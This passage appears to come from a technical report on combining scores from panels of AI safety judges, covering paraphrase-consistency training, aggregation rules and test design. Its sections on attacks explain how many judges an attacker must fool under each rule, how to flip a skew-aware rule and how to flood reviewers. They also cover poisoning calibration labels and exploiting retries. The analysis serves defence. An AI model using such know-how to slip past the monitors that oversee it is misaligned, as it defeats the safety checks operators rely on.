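Pinneri and Louizos used the rule to set a training target, not to combine scores in a working filter. They took answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and trained six guard models to give every paraphrase of an answer the same target score. The training needs no human labels because the target comes from each model's own scores.

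They measured success by the share of answers that flipped, meaning that at least one paraphrase got the opposite label at a threshold of 0.5. The table shows this share before and after training, grouped by the harm score of the original wording. It also shows accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of human-labelled replies.

| Guard model | Flips, harm score 0.75 or more | Flips, 0.25 to 0.75 | Flips, 0.25 or less | Accuracy |
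|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 50% → 22% | 83% → 61% | 0.3% → 0.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | 75% → 7% | 77% → 46% | 0.8% → 1.0% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% → 0% | 24% → 16% | 0.1% → 0% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% → 9% | 49% → 36% | 0.8% → 0.4% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% → 5% | 50% → 42% | 0.6% → 0.3% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
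| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% → 3% | 51% → 16% | 0.5% → 0.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

The most worrying result (first column) is that, before training, judges passed rewordings of between a third and three quarters of the answers they had confidently judged harmful. Training reduced these flips for all six models.

The improvement looks smaller when the answers are split at 0.5 instead. Before training, 59% to 80% of the answers that a model labelled harmful had a paraphrase that it labelled harmless, compared with 34% to 65% after training. Among answers labelled harmless, flips to harmful became more common for five of the six models. The large majority of answers are usually labelled harmless, so this increase can raise the overall flip rate. If 95% of answers were labelled harmless both before and after training, LLaMA Guard 8B's overall flip rate would have risen from 3.5% to 4.0%.

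A model can also be consistent and still be wrong. The two ShieldGemma models had some of the largest reductions in flips, yet they did worse than chance on BeaverTails.

### Why the mean produced so few flips

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the models towards the mean and the median of each set of paraphrases. The table shows the average change in accuracy, as a percentage of the starting accuracy.

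| Training target | Three larger models | Three smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.71% | −1.29% |
| Median | −0.6% | −1.46% |
| Skew-aware | +2.75% | +2.36% |

For the larger models, the gain of 2.75% is equivalent to about 1.8 percentage points.

Training towards the mean often produced fewer flips than skew-aware training. In the middle band of scores, the larger models flipped on 14% of answers after training towards the mean and on 29% after skew-aware training. For the smaller models, the figures were 3% and 32%. But training towards the mean seems to have reduced flips by pushing scores towards "safe", so far that some models no longer gave any answer a harm score of 0.75 or more. Because a model that calls every answer harmless never flips, flip rates alone are a poor way to compare the two methods.

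Responding to skew may not have caused the gain in accuracy. The skew-aware target is above the median harm score whenever the scores are symmetric or have a tail on the safe side, so it also pushes many scores towards "harmful". That push would help a judge that was too lenient, even without any measure of skew. Always training towards the 60th percentile would have separated the two explanations, but the comparison included only the mean, the median and the full rule.

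Accuracy also counts a missed harm and a false alarm equally, so a two-point gain could come entirely from fewer false alarms, even if missed harms rose.

Training also changed how well the scores were calibrated. Calibration error fell for the LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models, by up to 35% for LLaMA Guard 1B. Granite Guardian had the best calibration at the start, but its error rose from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points for the smaller version and from 8.7 to 12.7 for the larger. Temperature scaling then reduced the larger version's error to 4.5 points, but the smaller version's only to 7.3, still worse than before training.

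### Is the odd paraphrase a mistake?

Moving away from the tail makes sense if all the versions mean the same thing. The judge should then give them all the same score, so any difference between the scores is an error.

Some of the differences are plainly errors. Pinneri and Louizos wrote a set of polite and playful refusals by hand and checked that they were equivalent. LLaMA Guard 8B usually scored them all as safe, but the score for "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" differed by 0.99 from the score for a standard refusal on at least one prompt.

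The automatic paraphrases are less reliable. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote them and checked that each one kept the original meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, people had rated only 64% of the pairs it accepted at its basic setting as very similar. Requiring at least 98% confidence raised this to 92%, but the model then found fewer than 7% of the very similar pairs.

In one published example of what can go wrong, LLaMA Guard 8B gave the original answer, "Don't let anyone in", a harm score of 0.79 and its paraphrase, "Prevent any unauthorized access", a score of 0.10. The paraphrase is ordinary security advice, while the original could mean excluding people, so the different scores may have been correct. After training, the scores were 0.88 and 0.56, and both answers got the label "harmful".

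Recent work on harmless prompts supports the view that a harmful-looking tail is often noise. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi paraphrased 150 harmless prompts and found that five widely used classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases at their default thresholds. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt, based on the scores of its paraphrases, reduced false alarms to between 11% and 23%.

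However, the classifiers also missed many more attacks. On a set of jailbreaks, the share they caught fell from between 36% and 100% to between 10% and 42%. Four of the five caught only 10% to 14%, so they flagged attacks about as often as harmless paraphrases. One likely reason is that if every wording of a harmful prompt scores high, none of them stands out. Few operators would accept this trade-off when missed harms are worse than false alarms.

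A single high score among low ones can be correct even when all the paraphrases keep the original meaning. Suppose a request uses a code word for a drug, and six of seven paraphrases keep the code word while one replaces it with the drug's real name. The judge may understand only the plain version, in which case the six low scores are the errors. Before discarding an outlier, a system could send that paraphrase and the original to a stronger judge.

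### Why quartiles of five scores are unreliable

A panel usually has too few scores to show whether their distribution has a tail. With five scores, R's default method sets the quartiles to the second and fourth scores. Bowley's skewness then depends only on whether the middle score is closer to the second or the fourth, which is largely luck.

If five log-odds come from a uniform distribution, which has no skew, Bowley's measure is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58. With seven scores, the standard deviation is still 0.46, and about 80% of such panels would appear more skewed than the running example. For comparison, the typical error in Pasquazzi's simulations was about 0.20 with 40 observations and 0.14 with 80.

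Arachchige and Prendergast found similar uncertainty for a related quartile measure, which divides by the distance from the lower quartile to the median. With 50 observations from a normal distribution, where the true value is 0, the average 95% confidence interval was 1.92 wide. With 1,000 observations, it was 0.35 wide.

In a small panel, a slight change in one score can therefore reverse the sign of the skewness. If the middle score in the running example rises from 0.12 to 0.14, the skewness falls from 0.14 to −0.33. The negative value indicates a tail on the safe side, even though the 0.90 score is unchanged, and the rule's result rises from 0.09 or 0.14 to 0.17.

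The way software calculates quartiles can also change which percentile the rule takes. For the scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.90, R's default method gives a skewness of −0.65, so the rule takes the 75th percentile and returns 0.17. NIST's default method places the quartiles further out and gives a skewness of 0.36, so the rule takes the 25th percentile and returns 0.06.

Pasquazzi also studies an index that avoids some of these problems by using every score. It subtracts the median from the mean and divides by the average distance from the median. For the log-odds in the running example, the index is 0.52. It would be −0.02 if the 0.90 were 0.21, so it does respond to the lone alarm. It was also somewhat more precise in the simulations, with typical errors of about 0.16 and 0.11 for the two sample sizes. But seven scores are not enough to determine whether the highest one is a mistake,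 whatever formula is used.

### Learning the direction from past outcomes

Powell and colleagues studied groups of people forecasting events, and wanted to know when a small minority deserves more weight. Their method adds a term for skew to an extremized mean:

log-odds of harm = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of the mean score) + *c* × (excess skewness)^(1/3).

The numbers *a* and *b* control extremizing, as in the curve for averaged log-odds. A positive value of the new number, *c*, moves the combined score towards the tail, and a negative value moves it away.

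The method uses the classical definition of skewness instead of Bowley's. It averages the cubes of the scores' distances from the mean, then divides by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each distance and greatly enlarges the longest ones, so an outlier dominates the result.

Some skew is normal for scores between 0 and 1. When the mean is 0.1, scores have far more room above it than below it. Powell and colleagues therefore subtract the skewness of a beta distribution, a standard family of curves on that interval, with the same mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

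2*σ*(1 − 2*μ*)/(*μ*(1 − *μ*) + *σ*²).

In the running example, the scores have a mean of 0.229, a standard deviation of 0.278 and a skewness of 1.93. The beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a skewness of 1.19, so the excess skewness is 0.74, and its cube root is 0.905. The table shows the result for three values of *c*, with no extremizing (*a* = 0 and *b* = 1).

| *c* | Combined score | Verdict at 0.2 |
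|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | Flag |
| 0 | 0.23 | Flag |
| −0.5 | 0.16 | Allow |

The verdict changes at a *c* of about −0.19.

To find *c*, the operator fits a logistic regression to past messages whose true labels it knows. The two inputs are the log-odds of the mean and the cube root of the excess skewness. The mean already gives a lone judge in a panel of seven one seventh of the weight, so *c* is positive if lone alarms were right more often than that weight implies, even if they were usually wrong.

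Earlier sections considered two possible records for messages with scores like these. If 40% were harmful, a *c* of about 0.9 would bring the combined score to 0.40. If 12% were harmful, the right *c* would be about −0.86. Neither value depends on the costs of the two errors, which affect only the threshold.

### How well it forecast

Powell and colleagues tested the method on 462 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. The questions averaged about 500 forecasters each. They also tested it on 500 general-knowledge statements, using about 100 people's estimates of the probability that each statement was true. The table shows the average Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

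| Method | Geopolitical questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Extremized mean | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Mean of the five best forecasters | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Skew-adjusted extremized mean | 0.046 | 0.098 |

They fitted the methods on nine tenths of the questions at a time and scored them on the remaining tenth. In both datasets *c* was positive, which means the minority should have had more weight than it has in the mean. Adding the skew term reduced the extremized mean's score by about 25% on geopolitics and 10% on general knowledge.

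The effect on yes-or-no verdicts was smaller. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of correct verdicts rose from 91% to 95% for geopolitics. For general knowledge, the skew term corrected 17 verdicts and made 11 others wrong, a net gain of six in 500. At a threshold of 0.2, the skew term could improve or worsen the results.

Powell and colleagues suggest that the minorities did well because the information was "lumpy", meaning that a few people knew a decisive fact that moved their forecasts far from everyone else's. The general-knowledge results fit this explanation, since the 20 statements for which the skew term made the most difference had an average difficulty of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the data show only that skew predicted the outcome, and they acknowledge that something other than an informed minority could be the cause.

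Safety judges may resemble these forecasters in that one judge may know a chemical synonym the others don't. But they also malfunction in ways that people rarely do. In the debates between language models described earlier, the minority was right only about a quarter of the time. An operator therefore has no good reason to assume that *c* is positive for its own panel.

Reusing the published settings would be a mistake. Values of about *a* = −1, *b* = 4 and *c* = 2 worked well on both datasets, but they turn the running example into 0.017. The strong extremizing pushes scores away from a reference point of about 0.58, far above a typical filter's base rate, and the skew term is far too weak to compensate.

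### What goes wrong with seven judges

As a rule of thumb, Powell and colleagues recommend at least 30 past events and 30 forecasts per event. When they had few of both, the extremized mean did better without the skew term. An operator can easily collect 30 labelled messages, although a good number of them must be harmful. Assembling 30 different judges is harder. Thirty paraphrases scored by one judge would technically meet the target, but they wouldn't add a judge who knows something the others don't, which was the reason for following the minority.

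With seven judges, skewness is also a poor measure of how extreme the outlier is. If six scores are equal and the seventh is higher, the skewness is 2.04 whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.9. In the running example, lowering the top score from 0.90 to 0.50 reduces the cube root of the excess skewness only from 0.91 to 0.79.

The cube root also causes trouble near zero because it makes tiny values much larger. An excess skewness of 0.01 becomes 0.22, and −0.01 becomes −0.22. With *c* = 2, a negligible change in one score could multiply or divide the odds of harm by 2.4.

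The most serious problem for a safety filter is that a positive *c* moves the result toward the minority, whether the minority's scores are high or low. Suppose six judges return 0.25 and the seventh returns 0.01. The mean is 0.216, so the system should flag the message if that is a fair estimate of the risk. With *c* = 0.5, the low score pulls the result down to 0.12 and the system allows the message. The rule gives the seventh judge extra weight, as if it had special knowledge, but that judge may have missed what the other six detected.

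A lone alarm and a lone pass are different kinds of evidence, so the operator can give positive and negative skew separate coefficients in the regression, or set the coefficient for negative skew to zero. Estimating each extra coefficient takes more labelled messages, though, and the records may contain few lone passes on harmful messages.

### When a lone alarm is evidence

For a small panel, counting past outcomes is more reliable than measuring skew. The operator collects past messages that exactly one judge scored at 0.5 or higher, groups them by that judge, and finds the share of each group that was harmful. If a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, a lone alarm from a judge justifies a flag when that judge's share is at least 20%.

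Suppose 40 of 100 messages flagged only by judge A were harmful, compared with 5 of 100 flagged only by judge B. The system should then flag messages when only A raises an alarm and allow them when only B does, even if both cases have the same set of scores. Skewness can't distinguish these cases because it ignores which judge gave which score. Estimating these shares requires a reasonable number of messages. If three of ten were harmful, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

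The sample must include lone alarms that the system allowed, and the operator has to correct for any difference in base rates.

If there are no records, the judges' predictions of one another's estimates can help correct the average. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) addresses the problem that an average counts widely shared information many times and private information only once. Each judge gives its own estimate and predicts the average of the other judges' estimates. The combined estimate is three times the average estimate minus twice the average prediction.

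If all seven judges in the running example predict that the others will average 0.12, the result is 0.45. If the judge that gave the 0.90 score predicts that the others will also average 0.90, the result is only 0.22. This difference is reasonable because a judge that recognises an obscure slang term should predict that most of the others will miss it, while one that has misread an ordinary sentence will probably predict that they will agree with it.

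Rilling's method had a lower error than the mean in all 12 experiments with people, which covered tasks such as guessing calories and predicting basketball results. It was the best of seven methods in eight of them. The theoretical guarantee that it does at least as well as the mean applies to very large groups, and language models may be worse than people at predicting one another. An operator would need to test the judges' predictions before using the method, perhaps by asking each judge to predict the panel's average on a few hundred old messages.

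## How attackers can exploit each rule

If the judges' errors are accidental, it is useful to count how often a judge was right when it alone raised an alarm. But attackers can search for content that causes a particular error, and past records are then of little use for assessing their messages.

Most attackers want to get harmful content through. Others try to make the system flag so many harmless messages that users or reviewers stop trusting it. Still others try to corrupt a judge, or the labelled data the operator uses to calibrate it, so that later harmful messages get through without special wording. A rule that resists one of these attacks can offer little protection against another.

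### How many judges an attacker has to move

Suppose all seven judges score a harmful message 0.90, and an attacker can push a judge's score anywhere between 0 and 1. The table shows how many judges the attacker has to fool before the system allows the message at a threshold of 0.2. The last column shows how many the attacker has to fool to get a harmless message flagged when all seven would otherwise score it 0.05.

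| Rule | Judges to lower, to get harm through | Judges to raise, to cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 7 | 1 |
| Quorum of two, or 0.8 quantile | 6 | 2 |
| Mean | 6 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped from each end) | 5 | 2 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Mean of log-odds, scores limited to 0.01–0.99 | 4 | 2 |

With a quorum of *k* out of *n*, an attacker needs *n* − *k* + 1 "harmless" votes to get something harmful through and *k* "harmful" votes to cause a false alarm. These add up to *n* + 1, so if the quorum is lowered by one, the attacker needs one more vote to get something harmful through and one fewer to cause a false alarm.

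Under the mean rule, an attack's success depends on how far it lowers the judges' scores as well as how many judges it affects. The seven scores must total less than 1.4 for the message to pass, so if one judge stays at 0.90, the other six must average less than 0.083. If they fall only to 0.10, the mean is 0.214 and the system still flags the message.

Evasion is much easier when only one judge detects the harm. In the running example (0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90), lowering the 0.90 to just under 0.70 brings the mean below 0.2. To get past the maximum, the attacker has to bring both the 0.90 and the 0.20 below 0.20. The median and the trimmed mean allow the message even without an attack.

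Suppose one judge is stuck at 1.0 while the other six return 0.05. The mean is 0.186, so the faulty judge doesn't trigger a flag, but the maximum is always 1.0, so a system that uses it flags every message.

Statisticians usually compare rules by their breakdown point, the largest share of judgments that someone can corrupt without gaining full control of the result. This comparison can mislead the operator of a safety filter, because an attacker only needs a result below 0.2. The breakdown point is zero for a mean of unbounded values and one half for both the median and the geometric median, which Acharya and colleagues recommend after testing it on injected failures. But on harm scores between 0 and 1, the attacker in the table has to fool six judges to beat the mean and only four to beat the median.

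If the operator averages log-odds without limiting the scores, a single judge that returns a score below about one in ten billion outweighs six that return 0.90.

### Switching the branch of a skew-aware rule

Pinneri and Louizos's rule picks a percentile according to the skew of the scores. Using it to combine live scores would give attackers an unusual way to exploit the system. The table shows the results of applying the rule to three sets of seven scores, treating a skewness between −0.2 and 0.2 as symmetric.

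| Harm scores | Skewness | Percentile taken | Result | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.22, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | −0.12 | 60th | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| The same, with 0.22 lowered to 0.15 | 0.43 | 25th | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| The same as the first, with 0.40 and 0.45 raised to 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.27 | 25th | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Lowering one score by 0.07 cuts the result by two thirds and turns a flag into a pass, but barely changes the mean. The failure in the last row is worse. Two scores rise sharply, yet the system now allows the message because the rule discards them as a tail. This can't happen with the mean, median, trimmed mean, quantiles, maximum or quorums, which can never fall when a score rises.

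An attacker who controls one judge can also exploit the skew-adjusted mean, which follows a lone low score when its skew coefficient is positive.

### One change can fool several judges

The counts so far assume that the attacker has to fool each judge separately. Often one change to a text moves several of them.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges from 2024 on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies. They had a language model rewrite the replies in other styles, and new human labels matched the original ones in at least 99% of cases. They also tried three manipulations that kept the harmful content. The table gives the share of harmful replies each judge missed, with the manipulation that did the most damage across the four judges.

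| Judge | Original replies | Storytelling style | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Storytelling raised the miss rates of three judges, even though it wasn't designed to fool them. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies, but it missed every harmful reply after the manipulation. The HarmBench judge did well in this test, but a stronger version of a different manipulation raised its miss rate to 94%.

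Suppose an operator had combined these four judges with a quorum, and that their errors were independent within each condition. The quorums would have missed these shares of the harmful replies:

| Votes needed to flag | Original replies | After the manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| One | Less than 0.01% | 3% |
| Two | 0.4% | 33% |
| Three | 9% | 94% |

Acting on a single vote resists attacks by far the best, though its 3% miss rate could be as high as 12% if the judges share errors. At the judges' ordinary false-alarm rates, it would also flag about 46% of the harmless replies.

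Attacks can also work on judges they weren't designed for. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts developed against a different model got past guard models about 82% of the time on average. Training judges to resist attacks may make this worse. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that classifiers trained this way shared weak points even when their architectures differed, while classifiers without that training shared almost none. As a result, simple attacks on one trained classifier worked better on the others.

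Averaging gives partial protection when an attacker puts the same pressure on every judge. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a system averaged four models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It acted alone only if a calibrated check left one plausible answer, and otherwise asked a person. The researchers then told all four models that their peers had chosen the same wrong answer. When this turned a correct average into a wrong one, the system acted on the attacker's answer 12.1% of the time (± 5.5 points), compared with 28.7% for the worst single model.

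Attacks also worsen calibration, so a threshold such as 0.2 no longer corresponds to the intended level of risk. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) studied models that choose actions on web pages. Their calibration error was below 4 percentage points on clean pages and between 7 and 53 points on pages containing planted instructions. Requiring higher confidence before acting didn't reliably help, because the models were very confident in some of their wrong actions.

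### Do mixed panels resist attackers who adapt?

The answer seems to depend on whether the attacker adapts to one judge or to the whole panel.

A different judge can be very effective against an attacker who concentrates on one judge. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used other classifiers as "canaries" beside the main one. The best canary caught 46 of 49 attacks on the main classifier. The attacker knew a canary existed but could only hope the attack would also fool it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that committees of differently built models were the most effective defence for model judges. It also notes that the classic theorem on majority votes can't explain this result by itself, since the theorem assumes that members err independently.

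The evidence is less reassuring when the attacker optimises against the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chat model with weak safety training. Any one of them could block a request, so the combining rule is a maximum. They attacked each safeguard separately and then the full stack, using 100 harmful requests and running each attack three times.

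| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best of the six weaker safeguards | 65% |
| All six weaker safeguards, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| All six weaker safeguards, attacked together | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |

The prediction is based on the requests that got past all six safeguards when each was tested separately. The predicted gain over the best single safeguard was 17.4 points before rounding, but the actual gain was 7.4. None of the four pairs tested together did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair.

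The guard model provided nearly all the protection, but the 3% success rate against it came from only one kind of attack. A second attack, which used a language model to rephrase the requests, got past the guard 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many tries. An operator who had tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated how well its best judge resisted attacks.

False alarms were also more common than expected from the separate tests. The seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with a predicted 60%. They refused 398 of 400 requests in another set of tricky harmless requests.

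This is a harsh test of layering in general, because four of the six weaker safeguards almost never changed the outcome. Two of the seven safeguards also worked by altering what the model generates, so the stack wasn't a panel of judges in the sense used here. A panel of several strong judges might do much better. Still, the result suggests that an operator shouldn't multiply or intersect separately measured miss rates to predict how often a determined attacker will succeed.

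### Flooding the system with false alarms

Flooding matters even to an operator who considers missed harms far worse than false alarms, because false alarms take up reviewers' limited time. Suppose reviewers can read 100 flagged messages a day, and the system normally flags 50, of which ten are harmful. If an attacker adds 450 false alarms, the reviewers can read only a fifth of the queue, and about eight of the ten harmful messages go unread. If the system releases unread messages at the end of the day, those harmful messages get through even though the system flagged them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found a similar limit in its model of tiring reviewers, where the least danger got through when the system sent them only part of the traffic.

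Attackers can also use innocent users to cause flooding. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary photographs so that guard models would reject them, although people could see little or no difference. A user who downloaded such a picture and asked for help editing it would get a refusal. With realistic requests that the attacker hadn't seen, the attack worked on the targeted guard model 76% to 86% of the time. Common image processing, such as blurring, reduced the success rate in one test from 78% to between 61% and 71%.

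The same pictures fooled the other guard models only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, which strongly supports using a quorum. On a panel of all four models, the maximum would flag at least three quarters of the altered pictures. A quorum of two would flag at most about 11%, since at least one of the three untargeted models would also have to flag the picture. Shi and colleagues attribute the low figures to the models' different image encoders, so a panel whose members share an encoder would probably lose this protection. They also assumed that the attacker had full access to the targeted model, and didn't try to fool several models at once.

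### Corrupting a judge or its calibration data

An attacker who controls a judge doesn't need to find wording that fools it. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that tampering with the data used to fine-tune a safeguard could make it block legitimate users. The same kind of access could presumably make it miss some harmful messages. The earlier table shows that one corrupted judge can trigger the maximum rule on every message, but it can hide a message that the other six score at 0.90 only if the operator averages log-odds without limiting them.

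Calibration data is a more efficient target because the whole panel often shares one set of labels. Suppose 30 of 100 calibration messages with a raw score near 0.30 were harmful. If an attacker gets 15 of those 30 labelled harmless, perhaps through a user-feedback form, the fitted curve will convert 0.30 to about 0.15. If the same false labels affect every judge's curve, even taking the maximum score will let such messages through. Rerunning the judges on old messages won't reveal the problem because the judges themselves haven't changed, so the operator has to recheck a sample of the labels.

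An attacker might not need access to the labels, because some operators estimate the base rate of harm from recent traffic. If that rate is 5% and the attacker doubles the traffic with harmless messages, the estimate falls to 2.5%, and correcting for the new estimate lowers a calibrated score of 0.30 to 0.17. Limiting how much any one account can contribute to the estimate would prevent most of this.

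### What retries add

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the panel, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured a similar effect in the models that a panel protects. They put 313 undisguised harmful requests to several chat models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. An automatic judge labelled all those answers. If a judge wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that heavy sampling can pick out the judge's mistakes.

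The 63% figure also assumes that every message has the same chance of getting through. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the chance vary between requests according to a beta distribution. If the distribution has parameters 0.1 and 9.9, the average chance is still 1%, but the panel nearly always catches most messages and often misses a few. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts at the same message succeeds is then 22%, and even with 10,000 attempts it is only 50%. An attacker who doesn't mind which harmful message gets through can switch to a new one each time, which brings the figure for 100 attempts back to 63%.

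Retries can change which defence looks best. Feng and colleagues found that one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. Similarly, two panels with the same miss rate per attempt could differ greatly after 100 attempts.

Attackers who can see the panel's score do better than those who retry blindly, because they can keep whichever version scores lowest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that an attacker who tries *K* versions has an expected gain from errors in an averaged score of at most √(2 log *K*) standard deviations of the panel's error, or 3.0 for 100 versions and 4.3 for 10,000. Adding judges reduces that standard deviation, but if nine judges are worth only about two independent ones, as Kohli found, it falls by only about a third. The bound assumes that very large errors are no more common than in a normal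 distribution, even as the attacker learns from earlier scores, and a blind spot shared by the judges would violate that assumption.

### Making attacks harder

Attackers gain nothing by resending the same text if the system stores its first verdict and reuses it. Alotaibi and Ahmed stored verdicts this way for the model that graded their results, because its label changed on 4.7% of repeated identical calls. A stored verdict doesn't help once someone changes a word, so an operator could also give a lightly edited message the highest score that any earlier version from the same account received. Honest users who rephrase after a false alarm would then stay blocked, so they need some route to human review.

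Limits per account reduce the number of attempts. If the system suspends an account after five flags, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds before suspension only about 5% of the time. With twenty accounts, the chance rises to 63%, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the operator controls new accounts. The limit can also suspend legitimate users. One with a 5% false-alarm rate will collect about five flags in 100 messages, and someone who unknowingly uploads altered pictures could collect five in an afternoon. Counting only flags that a reviewer or a separate judge has confirmed would be fairer.

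Judges are harder to fool with one change when they read different inputs, such as the user's message, the model's reply, and the model's internal activity. Even so, Alotaibi and Ahmed's best probe of internal activity blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of the prompts that an attacker had adapted to it. Giving judges different instructions can also help. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which the choice of prompt template alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

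An operator can also treat disagreement as a warning. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) describes a check that raises an alarm when two phrasings or two systems give different answers, or when confidence is low. Setting the confidence cutoff requires no examples of attacks, because it is chosen so that about 5% of clean inputs trigger an alarm. The check can't detect an attack that makes both systems give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

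Keeping the judges secret helps because attackers find it harder to optimise against judges they can't identify or run. At a minimum, a public service can return its verdict without the underlying scores. An operator might also pick a random subset of judges for each message, but it should reuse that subset whenever the same text is resubmitted. Otherwise, an attacker can resubmit the text until it gets a subset that passes it.

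When a panel is confidential, as the one behind AILuminate is, outsiders can't tell whether it misses threats in one language or flags one group's ordinary speech, and the operator may not find out until users complain. A reasonable compromise is to publish the combining rule, the cost ratio and the error rates, including those under attack, and to let independent auditors test the judges under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing the rule tells attackers how many judges they have to fool, but a panel that is safe only while that number is secret probably wasn't very safe to begin with.

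## Testing the rule and fixing its threshold on held-out data

An operator that tests a rule on the same messages it used to choose the rule will underestimate the rule's error rate. Suppose 20 rules each miss 10% of harmful messages and their errors are independent. On a sample of 100 harmful messages, the luckiest rule will typically miss only about five.

The remedy is to split the labelled messages into three sets and use them in order:

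1. On the fitting set, fit each judge's calibration curve and any learned weights.
2. On the selection set, compare the candidate rules and choose one, along with its threshold.
3. On the test set, measure the chosen rule's missed harms and false alarms once, and report them.

If the operator adjusts the rule after a disappointing result, the next test needs new messages. All paraphrases of a message should go into the same set, because otherwise the test includes rewordings of messages already used to tune the rule. Putting the newest messages in the test set also helps, since the rule will have to work on future traffic.

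### Comparing rules fairly

The table shows the scores that two rules give to ten messages.

| | Mean of the judges' scores | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Four harmful messages | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Six harmless messages | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.85 |

The mean is the better rule here, even though the maximum does better when both use a threshold of 0.5. If a missed harm counts as 4 and a false alarm as 1, the mean has a weighted error of 16 at that threshold because it misses all four harmful messages. The maximum catches all four and raises two false alarms, for a weighted error of 2, but it does better only because it produces higher numbers. With a threshold of 0.3, the mean makes no errors, while no threshold brings the maximum's weighted error below 2.

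A fair comparison gives each rule the threshold that minimises its own cost on the selection set. The operator can also set the thresholds so that both rules flag the same share of harmless messages, then compare how many harmful messages each rule misses. If neither rule may flag any of the six harmless messages, the mean misses no harmful messages and the maximum misses two. This second method suits an operator that knows how many false alarms its reviewers can handle but is unsure of the cost ratio. Using the same threshold for both rules is fair only if a further calibration curve has turned each rule's output into a probability of harm.

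Cost estimates also have to reflect how common harm is in real traffic. With a cost ratio of 10, Hu found that Gemma-2-9B had the lowest cost when half the messages were harmful, Qwen2.5-32B when 5% to 25% were, and OLMo-2-7B when 1% were. An operator that calculated costs directly from a balanced benchmark would therefore choose Gemma even if only 1% of its real traffic were harmful, when OLMo would have a lower cost.

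### How many harmful messages a test needs

If a rule catches all 300 harmful messages in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the miss rate *p* at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01.

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful items without a miss.

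Telling two rules apart is harder. Both rules should score the same messages, so that the comparison depends only on the messages that one catches and the other misses. Let *δ* be the difference between the miss rates and *d* the share of harmful messages on which the rules disagree. From a formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the number of harmful messages needed is about

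7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²)/*δ*².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True miss rates | If the rules' misses are unrelated | If the worse rule misses everything the better one misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 150 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,700 | 780 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 1,600 |

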